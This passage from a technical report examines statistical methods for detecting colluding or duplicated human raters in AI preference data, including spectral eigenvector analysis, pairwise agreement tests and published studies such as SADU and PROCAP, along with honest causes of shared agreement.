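Take 200 raters who are right 70% of the time, and a group that colludes on half of its comparisons, so that $d = 0.42$. With 100 shared comparisons per pair, the threshold is 1.41 and the group needs about five accounts. With 30 shared comparisons, the threshold is 2.58 and it needs about eight. The change is gradual in practice, as these predictions for 100 shared comparisons show:

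| Accounts in the group | Eigenvalue without noise | Expected top eigenvalue | Match between eigenvector and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 2.83 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.68 | 2.87 | 29% |
| 6 | 2.10 | 3.05 | 55% |
| 8 | 2.94 | 3.62 | 77% |
| 12 | 4.62 | 5.05 | 91% |

The match is the squared overlap between the eigenvector and a vector that is nonzero only for the group. With five accounts, the top eigenvalue is barely above the noise limit of 2.83, so an analyst could easily miss the group by looking only at eigenvalues. The eigenvector is more helpful because, even with a match of 29%, a member's entry is typically about four times the size of an honest rater's. The effective number of raters in the eigenvector is about 30, compared with 67 for pure noise. Checking how concentrated the leading eigenvectors are is therefore especially useful near the threshold.

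These formulas are approximations. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved such a threshold for complex-valued Gaussian data as the numbers of variables and samples both become large. They conjectured that it also holds for real-valued data, and Johnstone and Paul cite later proofs. Preference labels are not Gaussian, and real datasets are finite. The best evidence that this matters little comes from genetics, where the data are also small whole numbers. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, simulated two populations of 50 people with 1,600 genetic markers each and varied how different the populations were. Below the predicted threshold, the top eigenvalue did not reveal the two populations. At the threshold, results varied, and above it, the method almost always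 succeeded.

The formulas also treat the errors for different pairs as independent, which is reasonable if each pair shares a different set of comparisons. When all raters label one common set, the noise limit is higher, but Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's results for that case give the same threshold for the group. On a common set of 100 comparisons, a rater with 70% accuracy will typically score a few points higher or lower by luck, which shifts all 199 of the rater's links in the same direction. Subtracting 0.16 from every entry would then leave an eigenvalue of about 8 that has nothing to do with collusion. Basing the subtraction on accuracies fitted to the same labels removes most of it.

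If some pairs of raters share more comparisons than others, the average number shared can be used for $n$, provided the analyst weights each link by the amount of evidence behind it. In the earlier example of random assignment, where the average was 1.5, a half-copying group would need about 29 accounts to reach the threshold.

### Testing every pair instead

The analyst could also skip the eigenvectors and test each pair separately. With 100 shared comparisons, the mean product of an honest pair has a standard error of 0.099, and a pair that colludes on half its comparisons averages 4.25 standard errors above the honest level. That would be very strong evidence against one pair chosen in advance, but among 19,900 pairs, some honest ones will agree unusually often by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides a 5% false-alarm rate equally among all the pairs, which raises the threshold to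 about 4.6 standard errors, or 81 agreements out of 100. Pairs that collude on half their comparisons average 79 agreements and reach 81 only about 36% of the time, so the test misses most of them.

A pairwise test easily finds exact copies, because they agree on all 100 comparisons, which is 8.5 standard errors above the expected rate. The spectral method would do worse here, since two exact copies produce an eigenvalue of only 0.84, well below the threshold of 1.41.

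Missing most colluding pairs doesn't necessarily mean missing the group. Five accounts form ten pairs, and one suspicious pair is enough to start an investigation. The table takes the smallest group above the eigenvalue threshold at each level of overlap and shows how the pairwise test would do on it, treating the pairs as independent:

| Shared comparisons per pair | Smallest group above the eigenvalue threshold | Chance that one colluding pair passes the strict test | Chance that at least one pair in the group passes |
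|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 accounts | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 8 accounts | 0.8% | 19% |
| 100 | 5 accounts | 36% | 99% |
| 300 | 3 accounts | over 99% | over 99% |

With 100 or more shared comparisons, pairwise testing is at least as good as the spectral method at detecting that a group exists. With 30, it would usually miss a group of eight that is just above the eigenvalue threshold. With fewer than 24, even perfect agreement can't pass the strict test, because honest raters who are 70% accurate agree perfectly too often. Eigenvectors can still find a group at these low levels of overlap because they combine weak evidence from many links, such as the 66 among the 12 accounts in the first row.

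A more lenient test that flags for investigation every pair with at least 76 agreements out of 100 will catch about 81% of half-copying pairs, along with only about three honest pairs. The honest pairs will usually be scattered around the graph, whereas the colluding pairs will share members.

The comparison also depends on the number of raters. The eigenvalue threshold grows with the square root of that number, but the pairwise bar grows much more slowly. This is because, as Ibrahim and colleagues show for pairwise statistics, the number of shared items needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Increasing the raters from 200 to 2,000 creates 100 times as many pairs, yet the strict bar rises only from 4.6 to about 5.5 standard errors. With 100 shared comparisons per pair, the same increase raises the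 smallest half-copying group above the eigenvalue threshold from five accounts to 12.

Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, study how to find a small correlated group among many independent variables. They prove that testing the largest pairwise correlation is close to the best possible method when the group stays at a small fixed size while the number of variables grows, but they expect it to do poorly for large groups. They also analyse a global test that adds up the correlations of all pairs. This test suits large groups, but a small group's correlations have little effect on the total. In our example, five half-copying accounts would raise the average mean product across all 19,900 pairs by only 0.0002.

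In theory, a scan test works better than any of these methods for groups of intermediate size. It adds up the correlations within every possible set of $g$ raters and takes the highest total. Apart from constant factors, it can detect correlations smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{g}$ than the pairwise test can. However, the number of possible sets is enormous, and Arias-Castro and colleagues believe that computing the test is fundamentally hard, although they have no proof. Patterson and colleagues suggest that no method will do much better than eigenvectors below the threshold, but there is reason to doubt this for small groups. Their two simulated populations each made up half the sample, whereas a small group can leave strong evidence in a few links, which even a simple pairwise test can find.

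Both methods take little enough compute to run on the same data. Pairwise tests are the better first check when the concern is a few accounts that copy nearly everything, or when pairs of raters share a hundred or more comparisons. Eigenvectors are more useful when pairs share only a few dozen comparisons, or when many accounts each copy a little.

### What accuracy and noise do to the evidence

Labeling errors by honest raters make copying easier to detect, because independent raters rarely make all the same mistakes. Copying is harder to detect when colluders add errors to the labels they copy.

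Exact copying adds less than 10 percentage points of agreement at 95% accuracy, compared with 42 at 70%. Sampling error is also smaller when raters are accurate, which makes up for some of the difference but not all of it. If $c$ is the mean product of an honest pair, the noise limit and the group's threshold are both multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This factor is 0.99 at 70% accuracy and 0.59 at 95%. For 200 raters with 100 shared comparisons per pair, exact copying looks like this:

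| Accuracy | Agreement of honest pairs | Points added by exact copying | Standard errors above an honest pair | Smallest group above the eigenvalue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 48 | 9.6 | 3 |
| 70% | 58% | 42 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 68% | 32 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 82% | 18 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 9.5 | 3.2 | 6 |

At 95% accuracy, two honest raters have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of agreeing on all 100 comparisons. With 19,900 pairs, we should expect roughly one honest pair to do so. Perfect agreement over 100 comparisons would therefore be weak evidence against any particular pair, and a pair would have to agree on all of 130 comparisons to pass the strict test. Real preference data are usually much noisier, as in Wu's experiment, so two accounts that always agreed would stand out after fewer comparisons.

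Partial copying reduces $d$ in proportion to the amount copied, and $d$ falls further if members copy different comparisons. If each account copies its own random half of a shared answer sheet, $d$ falls from 0.42 to 0.21. When pairs share 100 comparisons, the method then needs a group of eight accounts instead of five.

Members could also copy everything and then change some labels at random. If each account reverses a fraction $\epsilon$ of its labels, the excess from exact copying shrinks by a factor of $(1-2\epsilon)^2$. Reversing one label in five reduces the excess from 0.84 to 0.30, but it also lowers each account's accuracy from 70% to 62%, which makes the accounts more likely to fail gold questions. Per-rater checks therefore complement the search for groups when colluders add noise to hide their agreement.

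### Setting the alarm level by simulation

For textbook matrices, statisticians can calculate how far the largest noise eigenvalue is likely to stray above its limit. Patterson and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets from a single population, 1,000 with 100 people and 1,000 with 200. The simulated eigenvalues followed the theoretical distribution closely. Rater graphs are messier, with uneven overlap, estimated accuracies and shrunken weights, so it's safer to simulate the whole procedure.

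The analyst starts with the real assignment table, which lists the raters who saw each comparison, and an estimate of each rater's accuracy. For each comparison, the analyst simulates a random true label, then gives each assigned rater a label that matches it with probability equal to that rater's accuracy, independently of the other raters. The analyst runs the full search on these artificial labels, including the step that estimates accuracies, and records the largest eigenvalue. After 1,000 runs, setting the alarm level at the value that only ten runs exceeded gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The analyst should also record how concentrated the leading eigenvectors are and set a second alarm level from those values in the same way. An analyst who uses both alarms should measure how often at least one goes off in the simulations, since that will happen more often than either alone.

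Simulated comparisons should vary in difficulty as much as the real ones do. Otherwise, the simulated raters will agree too little on easy comparisons, and the alarm level may be too low. If a real eigenvalue exceeds the alarm level, the analyst can test the next one. Patterson and colleagues test each further eigenvalue as though it were the largest in a smaller matrix, and stop at the first that is not significant.

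An alarm shows only that independent errors are an unlikely explanation. Honest raters with shared opinions or problems with data collection can also set it off. In one genetic dataset, Patterson and colleagues traced an odd eigenvector to related people who should have been removed from the sample. In another, an unexplained eigenvector correlated with the laboratory plates used to process the samples. A vendor might see something similar if one batch of raters received different instructions or a faulty interface.

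Simulating honest raters measures the false-alarm rate but not how many groups the search misses. To measure misses, the analyst can insert artificial copies into the real data. For example, the analyst picks five raters at random, draws up a shared answer sheet for all their comparisons, and replaces half of each rater's labels with answers from the sheet. The signal is strongest when the same half is replaced for everyone, so choosing the half separately for each rater gives a harder test. The sheet should be about as accurate as the raters, because an unusually good or bad one would change their accuracies as well as their agreement. After running the search, the analyst records whether it raised an alarm about the inserted group and how many of the five raters it identified. An alarm caused by something already in the data doesn't count. Repeating this a few hundred times for different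 group sizes and amounts of copying gives a detection rate for each combination.

The inserted groups should include some large ones. Jaffe and colleagues simulated 20 classifiers labelling 10,000 items, with one correlated group that they enlarged from one classifier to ten. Up to a size of six, their method's final labels were about as accurate as those of a method given the true structure. Beyond that, its performance declined as it began to misidentify the groups. With 10,000 items, sampling error was very small, so more overlap would probably not have helped much. Performance probably declined because the group made up too large a share of the classifiers, leaving too few independent ones for comparison.

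The vendor can also use these detection rates to interpret a search that finds nothing. If the search catches 95% of inserted groups of eight but only 20% of inserted groups of three, an empty result is good evidence against a group of eight that copies the way the inserted groups did, but only weak evidence against a group of three. The vendor would need more shared comparisons to look for a group that small.

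## What published tests of collusion detection found

Most published tests of collusion detection also use artificial colluders. Researchers simulate a group or insert one into real data, run their method and count how many members it finds. The main tests appeared between 2014 and 2021 and concern crowdsourced product ratings, simple labelling tasks and computer programs that classify data. They cover five methods. Two of these, the determinant scores of Jaffe and colleagues and the low-rank procedure of Traganitis and Giannakis, end in spectral clustering. The other three use no eigenvectors.

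A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 turned up no test of collusion detection on preference data for AI training. The closest recent work judges raters one at a time, as Liu and colleagues do. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of which raters to count can therefore matter a great deal, but this result is not evidence about copying. Lack of data may be one reason for the gap. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had come with fully open human preference data as of 2026.

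### Raters who admitted copying

*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) provides the best evidence about human colluders. It uses ratings from 123 people, supplied by a large e-commerce company. Nearly all of them had scored the same 20 products from 1 to 10. When asked afterwards, 36 people admitted colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 members. Group members gave similar but not identical scores, presumably to avoid detection.

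The detection method subtracts each product's average score from the scores raters gave it, which leaves a list for each rater of how far they departed from the average. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and around 0 if they are unrelated. It treats any two raters whose similarity is above 0.85 as colluding.

The method found 94.7% of the colluders (its recall), and 85.7% of the raters it flagged had colluded (its precision). These rates are consistent with it finding 36 of 38 colluders and wrongly flagging six of the 85 honest raters, although the paper's text mentions only 36 admissions.

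The six false flags are unlikely to be due to chance. Two raters with unrelated tastes would have well under a one in 100,000 chance of a similarity above 0.85 across 20 products, and 123 raters form only 7,503 pairs. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that some of the six may have colluded without admitting it, and acknowledge that the method can also flag people with very similar preferences. Two generous raters might also look alike, because both would rate almost every product higher than the average rater does. The simulated honest raters in the same study had no such shared tastes or habits, and precision in the simulation was 99% even when half the raters colluded.

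The 85.7% precision also depends on how common collusion was. Nearly a third of these raters colluded, and the researchers say their data are biased towards collusion. Among 1,000 raters with 20 colluders, the same error rates would give about 19 correct flags and 69 false ones, so only 22% of the flagged raters would be colluders. The true figure would probably be lower still, because each honest rater would have more people to resemble. The researchers also chose this method after trying several on the same data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

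A cut-off of 0.85 would not transfer well to preference labels. Two honest raters who are each right 95% of the time have a 13% chance of both getting all 20 comparisons right, which would make their labels identical and their similarity 1. The same cut-off would miss most partial copying, because if two raters are 70% accurate and share half their labels, the mean product of their labels is only 0.58. In *ACCD*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) present a clustering method that adapts to the data, and they note that most earlier research required a preset threshold.

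A spectral method would probably have found the larger colluding groups in these ratings but could have missed groups of two or three, which a pairwise test can catch. With 123 raters and 20 shared products, the threshold from the previous section is $\sqrt{123/20}$, or about 2.5. If colluding pairs have an excess similarity of 0.85, a group needs at least four members to exceed that threshold. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that honest raters are independent.

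### Counting a group as one rater

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also measured how much the colluders distorted the results. In one example from their data, two independent raters gave a product scores of 2 and 3, and three colluders each gave it a 5. The five scores average 4.0. If the three colluders count as one person, the average is 3.33, so collusion raised it by 20%.

Their correction replaces each detected group with a single rater, whose score is the average of its members' scores. For $n$ raters and $k$ groups $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the corrected average for a product is

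$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ in no group}} R_i + \sum_{r=1}^{k} \text{mean}(c_r)}{n + k - \sum_{r=1}^{k} |c_r|}$$

where $R_i$ is rater $i$'s score, $\text{mean}(c_r)$ is the average score in group $r$ and $|c_r|$ is the number of members. The denominator is the number of raters left after each group has become one.

The researchers compared the results with the averages they would have obtained by using the admitted groups:

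| Error in a product's average score | No correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median product | 5.33% | 0.70% |
| Worst product | 17.94% | 2.85% |

The colluders did not appear to be trying to promote or hurt any product. Each group distorted the averages by repeating one opinion several times, and the distortion varied too much between products for a fixed adjustment to remove it.

The correction requires knowing which raters colluded with each other, as well as which raters colluded. Suppose five colluders give scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the method splits them into a pair who gave 1 and 2 and a trio who gave 3, 4 and 5. The two groups' averages are 1.5 and 4, so the colluders count as two raters with an average of 2.75, instead of one rater with a score of 3. Recall and precision would still be perfect, since the method flagged all five and no one else. Those two measures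 are therefore not enough to judge a method for a developer who wants to keep a group's opinion but count it once.

### Colluders who copy only some answers

Artificial colluders let researchers vary how much a group copies. Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 raters and 5,000 items with three possible labels. Each rater labelled about a fifth of the items, so a typical pair had 200 items in common. The colluders chose the same wrong label on a random set of items.

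In the easier version, the colluders labelled all other items correctly, so their labels were exact copies of each other's. The procedure detected them almost perfectly, both when the number of colluders varied and when the share of items they corrupted varied.

In the harder version, the colluders made ordinary, independent errors on the other items. The procedure detected them accurately when they were numerous or corrupted many items. When they corrupted only a few items, it put all the raters into one cluster and detected no colluders. This is the more worrying result for preference data, because a group promoting a cause has good reason to behave normally on unrelated comparisons.

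The procedure may not have used all the evidence of collusion in the data. In that experiment, 18 of the 60 raters were colluders. With two labels, honest accuracy of 70% and the same overlap, 18 raters who coordinated on 5% of items would produce an excess-agreement eigenvalue of about 1.6, well above the threshold of 0.55. This calculation assumes good estimates of every rater's accuracy. It suggests that analysts shouldn't treat a single cluster as proof that nobody colluded, and should also check the eigenvectors of the excess agreement directly.

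Yuan and colleagues tested a different form of partial copying with SADU, which is not a spectral method. SADU starts with each account in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no pair is similar enough to merge. It then scores each group's majority answers on a few gold questions and flags groups with low scores.

In the main simulation, 60 of 100 accounts belonged to one attacker. Five accounts answered each of the 200 questions, which had four options each. Honest raters were right 85% of the time. The attacker's accounts shared an answer to each question that was no better than a random guess, and each account departed from it 10% of the time.

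As the researchers raised this noise to 30%, precision stayed fairly stable and recall fell, though they describe both as still high. They show these results as curves and give few exact figures. On three real datasets with simulated attackers, precision and recall fell slightly as noise rose. Noise also weakened the attack. On one of these datasets, the final labels were 89% accurate at 30% noise, even without filtering.

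Noise interferes more with detection when there are only two options. With four options and 30% noise, two of the attacker's accounts agree 52% of the time, compared with 25% for two random guessers. With two options and the same noise, they agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessers, so the excess agreement falls from 27 percentage points to 8.

SADU did worse with two options, even at the usual 10% noise. Its precision was 0.84 and its recall was 0.83, so it found roughly 50 of the attacker's 60 accounts and wrongly flagged nine or ten of the 40 honest ones. Filtering still raised the accuracy of the final labels from 51% to 85%, because the attacker had controlled most of the workforce. If only a few accounts colluded, losing almost a quarter of the honest raters could do more harm than the collusion.

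SADU uses gold questions to identify suspicious groups, so it would also fail to flag a careful person with several accounts. To find duplicated raters, an analyst would have to examine the groups themselves, whatever their scores on those questions.

In these tests, SADU also failed in some runs when weak links got too much weight. Raising $\theta$, the setting that controls how far SADU shrinks links based on few shared questions, from 1.3 to 1.9 doubled the weight of a pair with three shared questions. In one run, SADU then put every account in a normal group and found none of the attacker's accounts. In another, it put every account in the attacker's group, so precision was only 0.58. In both cases, a few accounts with little overlap had happened to match raters on the other side, which joined the two groups.

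### Groups that are too small or too large

A small group can be hard to find even when its members copy almost everything. On the real datasets, SADU's precision and recall were relatively low when the attacker controlled only 10% of accounts. Many of those accounts had answered few of the same questions, so they did not form a clear group.

Traganitis and Giannakis saw a similar problem when they added simulated colluders to six real datasets with 39 to 269 raters. For these tests, they reported only the accuracy of the final labels, not how many colluders they found. Accuracy dipped on some datasets when 10% of raters colluded but was higher when more did.

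They suspect the clustering stage is at fault. If it splits the honest raters instead of isolating a small group of colluders, the procedure merges many honest raters' labels into one vote and loses a lot of good information.

The low-rank stage tends to lose groups with fewer than about $\sqrt{m}$ members. This could explain a dip on the smallest dataset, where 10% of 39 raters is three people, well below the limit of six. But four other datasets had 164 to 269 raters, so 10% was 16 to 26 people, and the limit was at most 13 to 16. Any dip on those four more likely came from the clustering stage.

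The spectral method can also fail when the dependent group is large. In the simulation of 20 classifiers by Jaffe and colleagues, it recovered the groups without error when the dependent group had up to six members and failed completely when it had more than seven. A group of seven was 35% of the total, so the failure began well before the group became a majority. The dependence was fairly loose. With accuracies in the middle of the ranges they used, two members of the group would agree on 68% of items, compared with 52% for two independent classifiers.

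Treating the larger cluster as the honest one also fails when most raters are colluders. In tests by Traganitis and Giannakis, this rule worked well until about half the raters were colluders. Relying on one trusted rater instead gave more accurate labels than the competing methods for most of the proportions of colluders tested.

These tests used a randomly chosen honest rater as the trusted rater. A vendor could get the same information by having an employee label the common set. A trusted rater identifies the honest cluster only if the clustering is correct, and an employee with unusual tastes could be a poor choice for preference data.

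Several groups can also be harder to handle than one. Yuan and colleagues simulated a workforce in which one to four attackers controlled 80% of the accounts, split equally among them. SADU had high precision and recall with one or two attackers, but both fell with more. On real datasets of film reviews and dog photographs, both stayed high, although with four attackers the final labels for the dog photographs improved little. The photographs were difficult and only a fifth of the accounts were honest, so even with most of the attackers' accounts removed, there was too little good information to identify the dogs.

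### Estimating a collusion probability for each pair

Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, propose PROCAP, a statistical alternative to spectral clustering. It estimates the probability $h$ that two raters collude on any given item. It can therefore account for a rater who colludes with one person on some items and with someone else on others, which is hard to represent with methods that put each rater in a single group.

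PROCAP assumes that two raters always give the same label when they collude and judge independently when they don't. Suppose they agree on $A$ shared comparisons and disagree on $D$, and independent raters with their accuracies would agree with probability $q$. If raters are equally good at recognising both labels, the log-likelihood for the pair is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(h) = A \ln\left[h + (1-h)q\right] + D \ln\left[(1-h)(1-q)\right]$$

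The first term covers agreements, which can come from collusion or independent work, and the second covers disagreements, which can come only from independent work. The best estimate of $h$ is the value that maximizes $\ell(h)$.

For example, two raters who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of comparisons. If they agree on 79 out of 100, the best estimate is $h = (0.79 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) = 0.5$. The observed agreement is about 19,000 times as probable with $h = 0.5$ as with $h = 0$. When the accuracies are known, this estimate equals the accuracy-corrected kappa.

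In practice, PROCAP must estimate the accuracies too. It sums the log-likelihoods of all pairs and alternates between updating the collusion probabilities and the accuracies. Because luck often makes honest pairs agree slightly more than expected, it also subtracts a penalty that pushes small values of $h$ to exactly zero. It flags the pairs whose $h$ remains positive. When PROCAP estimates the true labels, it gives less weight to matching labels from pairs with a high $h$.

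A standard rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), sets the size of the penalty, so an extra pair is flagged only if doing so improves the fit enough. For a pair with 100 shared comparisons, the log-likelihood must rise by about 2.3. If the rule worked separately for each pair, about 1.6% of honest pairs would be flagged by chance. That is less than one pair among 10 raters but about 300 pairs among 200 raters, so an analyst with a large workforce would need a stricter rule.

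Song and colleagues tested PROCAP on ten simulated raters who were each right 70% of the time when working alone. Three or five of them colluded, on either half or all of the items. The researchers varied the number of items, from 25 to 1,000, and how often the colluders' shared answer was right. They repeated each test 100 times.

When five raters always submitted the same random guess, majority voting and the usual models of independent raters were right only about half the time. PROCAP exceeded 80% accuracy when there were many items. It failed when the five always submitted the same wrong answer, because its starting assumption is that most raters are honest. Gold questions would reveal such a group immediately.

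The simulations also showed that more data can make detection worse if the model of honest work is wrong. One version of PROCAP assumes that every rater has the same accuracy. When three colluders guessed at random on half the items, this version was less likely to identify the correct pairs with 1,000 items than with fewer. A version with a separate accuracy for each rater performed well but needed more items.

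This weakness is much more obvious on real data. The bluebird dataset contains labels from 39 people, who each judged whether 108 photographs showed an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak. Its raters form 741 pairs. Here are the results for it and three other datasets under different models of honest work:

| Dataset | Pairs tested | Shared items per pair | Flagged: same accuracy for everyone | Flagged: one accuracy per rater | Flagged: separate accuracy for each label |
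|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 741 | 108 | 446 | 305 | 0 |
| Ducks | 1,310 | 143 | 967 | 1,300 | 301 |
| Tweets | 1,005 | 10 | 494 | 740 | 445 |
| Document relevance | 688 | 16 | 326 | 227 | 198 |

The zero is the most believable of the bluebird results because the labels from the model that produced it were 88% accurate, compared with 76% and 58% for the other two models.

Shared difficulty with one species could explain many of the false links. Suppose two independent raters recognise buntings 95% of the time but grosbeaks only 55% of the time. Each is right 75% of the time overall, so a model that assigns each rater a single accuracy predicts that they will agree on 62.5% of photographs. They will actually agree on 70.5%, because both make most of their mistakes by calling grosbeaks buntings. PROCAP would estimate that they collude on about 21% of photographs.

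No one knows how many pairs colluded in these four datasets, so the table can't show which flags were correct. The duck results also changed greatly when the researchers gave the most detailed model the true proportion of photographs that contained ducks. The number of flagged pairs rose from 301 to 878, and the accuracy of the final labels rose from 60% to 91%, compared with 61% for the same model without collusion detection. Allowing for dependence between raters can therefore be useful even when it would be wrong to accuse them of collusion. The 878 flagged pairs were two-thirds of the total, and it seems unlikely that so many people were copying. They may have mistaken the same geese or grebes for ducks.

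### How often the true colluders were known

Yuan and colleagues also caught a real attacker on ChinaCrowds, a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. Twelve accounts worked on a task with 300 two-option questions, and one person controlled seven of the accounts. The researchers ran SADU after the first 300 answers, when ten accounts had taken part. It flagged all six accounts that the attacker had used so far, along with one of the four honest raters. The attacker's six accounts shared bank account details, which is strong evidence, independent of their answers, that one person controlled them. Two more accounts joined later, and SADU classified both correctly after each had answered six questions.

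This case and the product survey are the only tests in the five studies with known human colluders:

| Method | Spectral? | Test data | Evidence about who colluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | 123 people rating products | Admissions |
| SADU | No | 12 accounts on a live task | Shared bank details |
| SADU | No | Simulations and three real datasets | Simulated attackers |
| Determinant scores | Yes | 20 simulated classifiers | Simulated group |
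| Low-rank procedure | Yes | 60 simulated raters and six real datasets | Simulated colluders |
| PROCAP | No | 10 simulated raters | Simulated group |
| PROCAP | No | Four real datasets | None |

Song and colleagues also ran PROCAP on the product ratings, after converting each score from 1 to 10 into one of four labels and treating scores within one point of each other as a match. When the model allowed a different accuracy for each label, the results clearly showed the groups that had admitted colluding, along with some false links. They present these results only as an image and don't report recall or precision, so it's hard to say whether PROCAP did better than cosine similarity.

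The tests give good reason to expect that a vendor can find a sizeable group of raters whose answers are near-exact copies, if they rated enough of the same comparisons. The evidence is much weaker for small groups and for raters who coordinate on only a few comparisons. The tests also provide little basis for ranking the methods, because each test used different data, kinds of collusion and measures of success.

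The evidence for spectral methods comes from simulated colluders and from programs that make similar errors. Jaffe and colleagues tested a spectral method on 16 programs of four types, all built to recognise gamma rays. The method correctly grouped the strongly dependent programs, including the support vector machines. Each program was trained on a separate random sample, and none had copied another's answers. The test therefore shows that the method can detect real dependence, but not that it can distinguish copying from a shared way of making decisions.

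Testing a spectral method on known human colluders would be fairly easy. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues released their ratings publicly in 2014, and a computer can find the eigenvectors of a matrix for 123 raters in less than a second. Neither of the spectral studies used those data.

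## Honest raters who agree more than independence predicts

An eigenvector can show that certain raters agree more than their accuracies explain, but not why. The matrix it comes from has only one number for each pair of raters, an average over all their shared comparisons, and very different causes can produce the same average.

Suppose ten raters favor long answers. Each picks the answer most people prefer 90% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 50% of the time when it is the shorter one. If both kinds of comparison are equally common, each rater is 70% accurate. The ten have never been in contact, yet any two of them agree on 66% of comparisons instead of the 58% expected from independent raters. Ten colluders who share about 19% of their labels would also agree on 66%. Every pair in either group has an excess mean product of 0.16, so the two groups produce the same matrix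 and the same eigenvectors. Among 200 raters with 100 shared comparisons per pair, either group would be just large enough to distinguish from noise.

To cover honest groups like this one, the formula for independent raters needs an extra term. Let $a_i(z)$ be rater $i$'s reliability on comparisons with some feature $z$, such as the longer answer being the popular one. If two raters judge each comparison separately, then

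$$E[c_{ij}] = a_i a_j + \operatorname{Cov}\big(a_i(z),\, a_j(z)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when two raters tend to do well on the same comparisons and badly on the others. In the example, both raters have a reliability of 0.8 on one kind of comparison and 0 on the other, so the covariance is 0.16.

The analyst can remove this term by looking at each kind of comparison separately. Where the longer answer is popular, the ten raters are 90% accurate and agree 82% of the time, exactly as independent raters would. Their excess agreement disappears in the other half too, whereas colluders who share random labels would still show excess agreement in both halves. This works only for features the analyst has thought of and can measure. Leaving one out can change the results a great deal. PROCAP, for example, flagged between 0 and 446 pairs in the bluebird data, depending on its model of honest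 work.

### Five honest causes

| Cause | Where the extra agreement appears | What should make it shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values or culture | Comparisons that divide the population, such as political ones | Comparing the raters with others of the same background |
| Same instructions or trainer | Comparisons that a particular rule decides | Comparing the raters with others from the same training batch |
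| Skill in one topic | That topic, mostly as shared correct answers | Estimating accuracy separately for each topic |
| Taste for long or confident answers | Any topic, if the two answers differ in length or tone | Separating comparisons by which answer is longer or more confident |
| Same AI assistant | Any topic, including shared mistakes | Comparing the raters' choices with the assistant's |

Shared instructions can produce agreement that looks almost exactly like copying. If a trainer tells one batch of raters that an answer without sources always loses, and this rule decides 10% of comparisons, raters who follow it will agree on all of that 10%, just as they would if they had copied each other's answers. A batch that learned its instructions well could therefore look more suspicious than one that ignored them.

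Shared skill usually produces a weaker signal. Suppose a group of mathematicians gets 95% of mathematics comparisons right and 65% of the others, and a fifth of all comparisons are in mathematics. Two of them would agree only 2.9 percentage points more often than independence predicts from their overall accuracy of 71%. With 100 shared comparisons per pair, the group would need about 26 members among 200 raters to be detectable.

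Shared working conditions might also make raters agree more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress could change which answers people reward, and that colleagues under the same pressure might shift in the same direction. They offer no data for this hypothesis, and they note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with much less from preference ranking. If the effect exists, it should rise and fall with working conditions, which would help distinguish it from the effect of a stable shared culture.

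### Agreement within demographic groups

The most detailed evidence here on shared values comes from people who judged whether text was unsafe or offensive, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, start with groups defined by what raters report about themselves, such as their age, gender, race or region. They measure agreement within a group, $C_I$, and agreement between its members and everyone else, $C_X$, then divide one by the other:

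$$\text{GAI} = \frac{C_I}{C_X}$$

A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. To check whether a different value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the ratio each time.

In the first dataset, 104 raters in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the second, 4,309 raters from eight world regions judged whether 4,554 social media posts were offensive, with about 24 raters per post. The table shows some of the groups whose ratios differed significantly from chance. Its agreement scores run from about 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

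| Group | Task | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Safety | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | Safety | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | Safety | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| North Americans | Offensiveness | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Sub-Saharan Africans | Offensiveness | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| People over 50 in the Sinosphere | Offensiveness | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

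These ratios show real group differences, but the extra agreement is small in absolute terms. If preference labels showed the same gap as the White men's scores, 0.045, the gap would look like copying about 5% of labels. With 200 raters and 100 shared comparisons per pair, a group with that gap would need about 33 members to stand out from the noise. Two people who are 70% accurate and share half their labels would have a mean product of 0.58, far above any score in the table. Demographic background alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a small group of nearly identical raters, though it could easily produce a large group with slight extra agreement.

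The Asian women agreed less with each other than with the other raters, which suggests that the category contained several viewpoints. Controlling for culture by comparing people with the same demographic profile may therefore remove only part of its effect. Some of these groups were also tiny. The safety dataset had only nine White men, and Prabhakaran and colleagues trace the men's high agreement to a tendency to answer "safe", which the men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

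### Clustering raters to preserve their views

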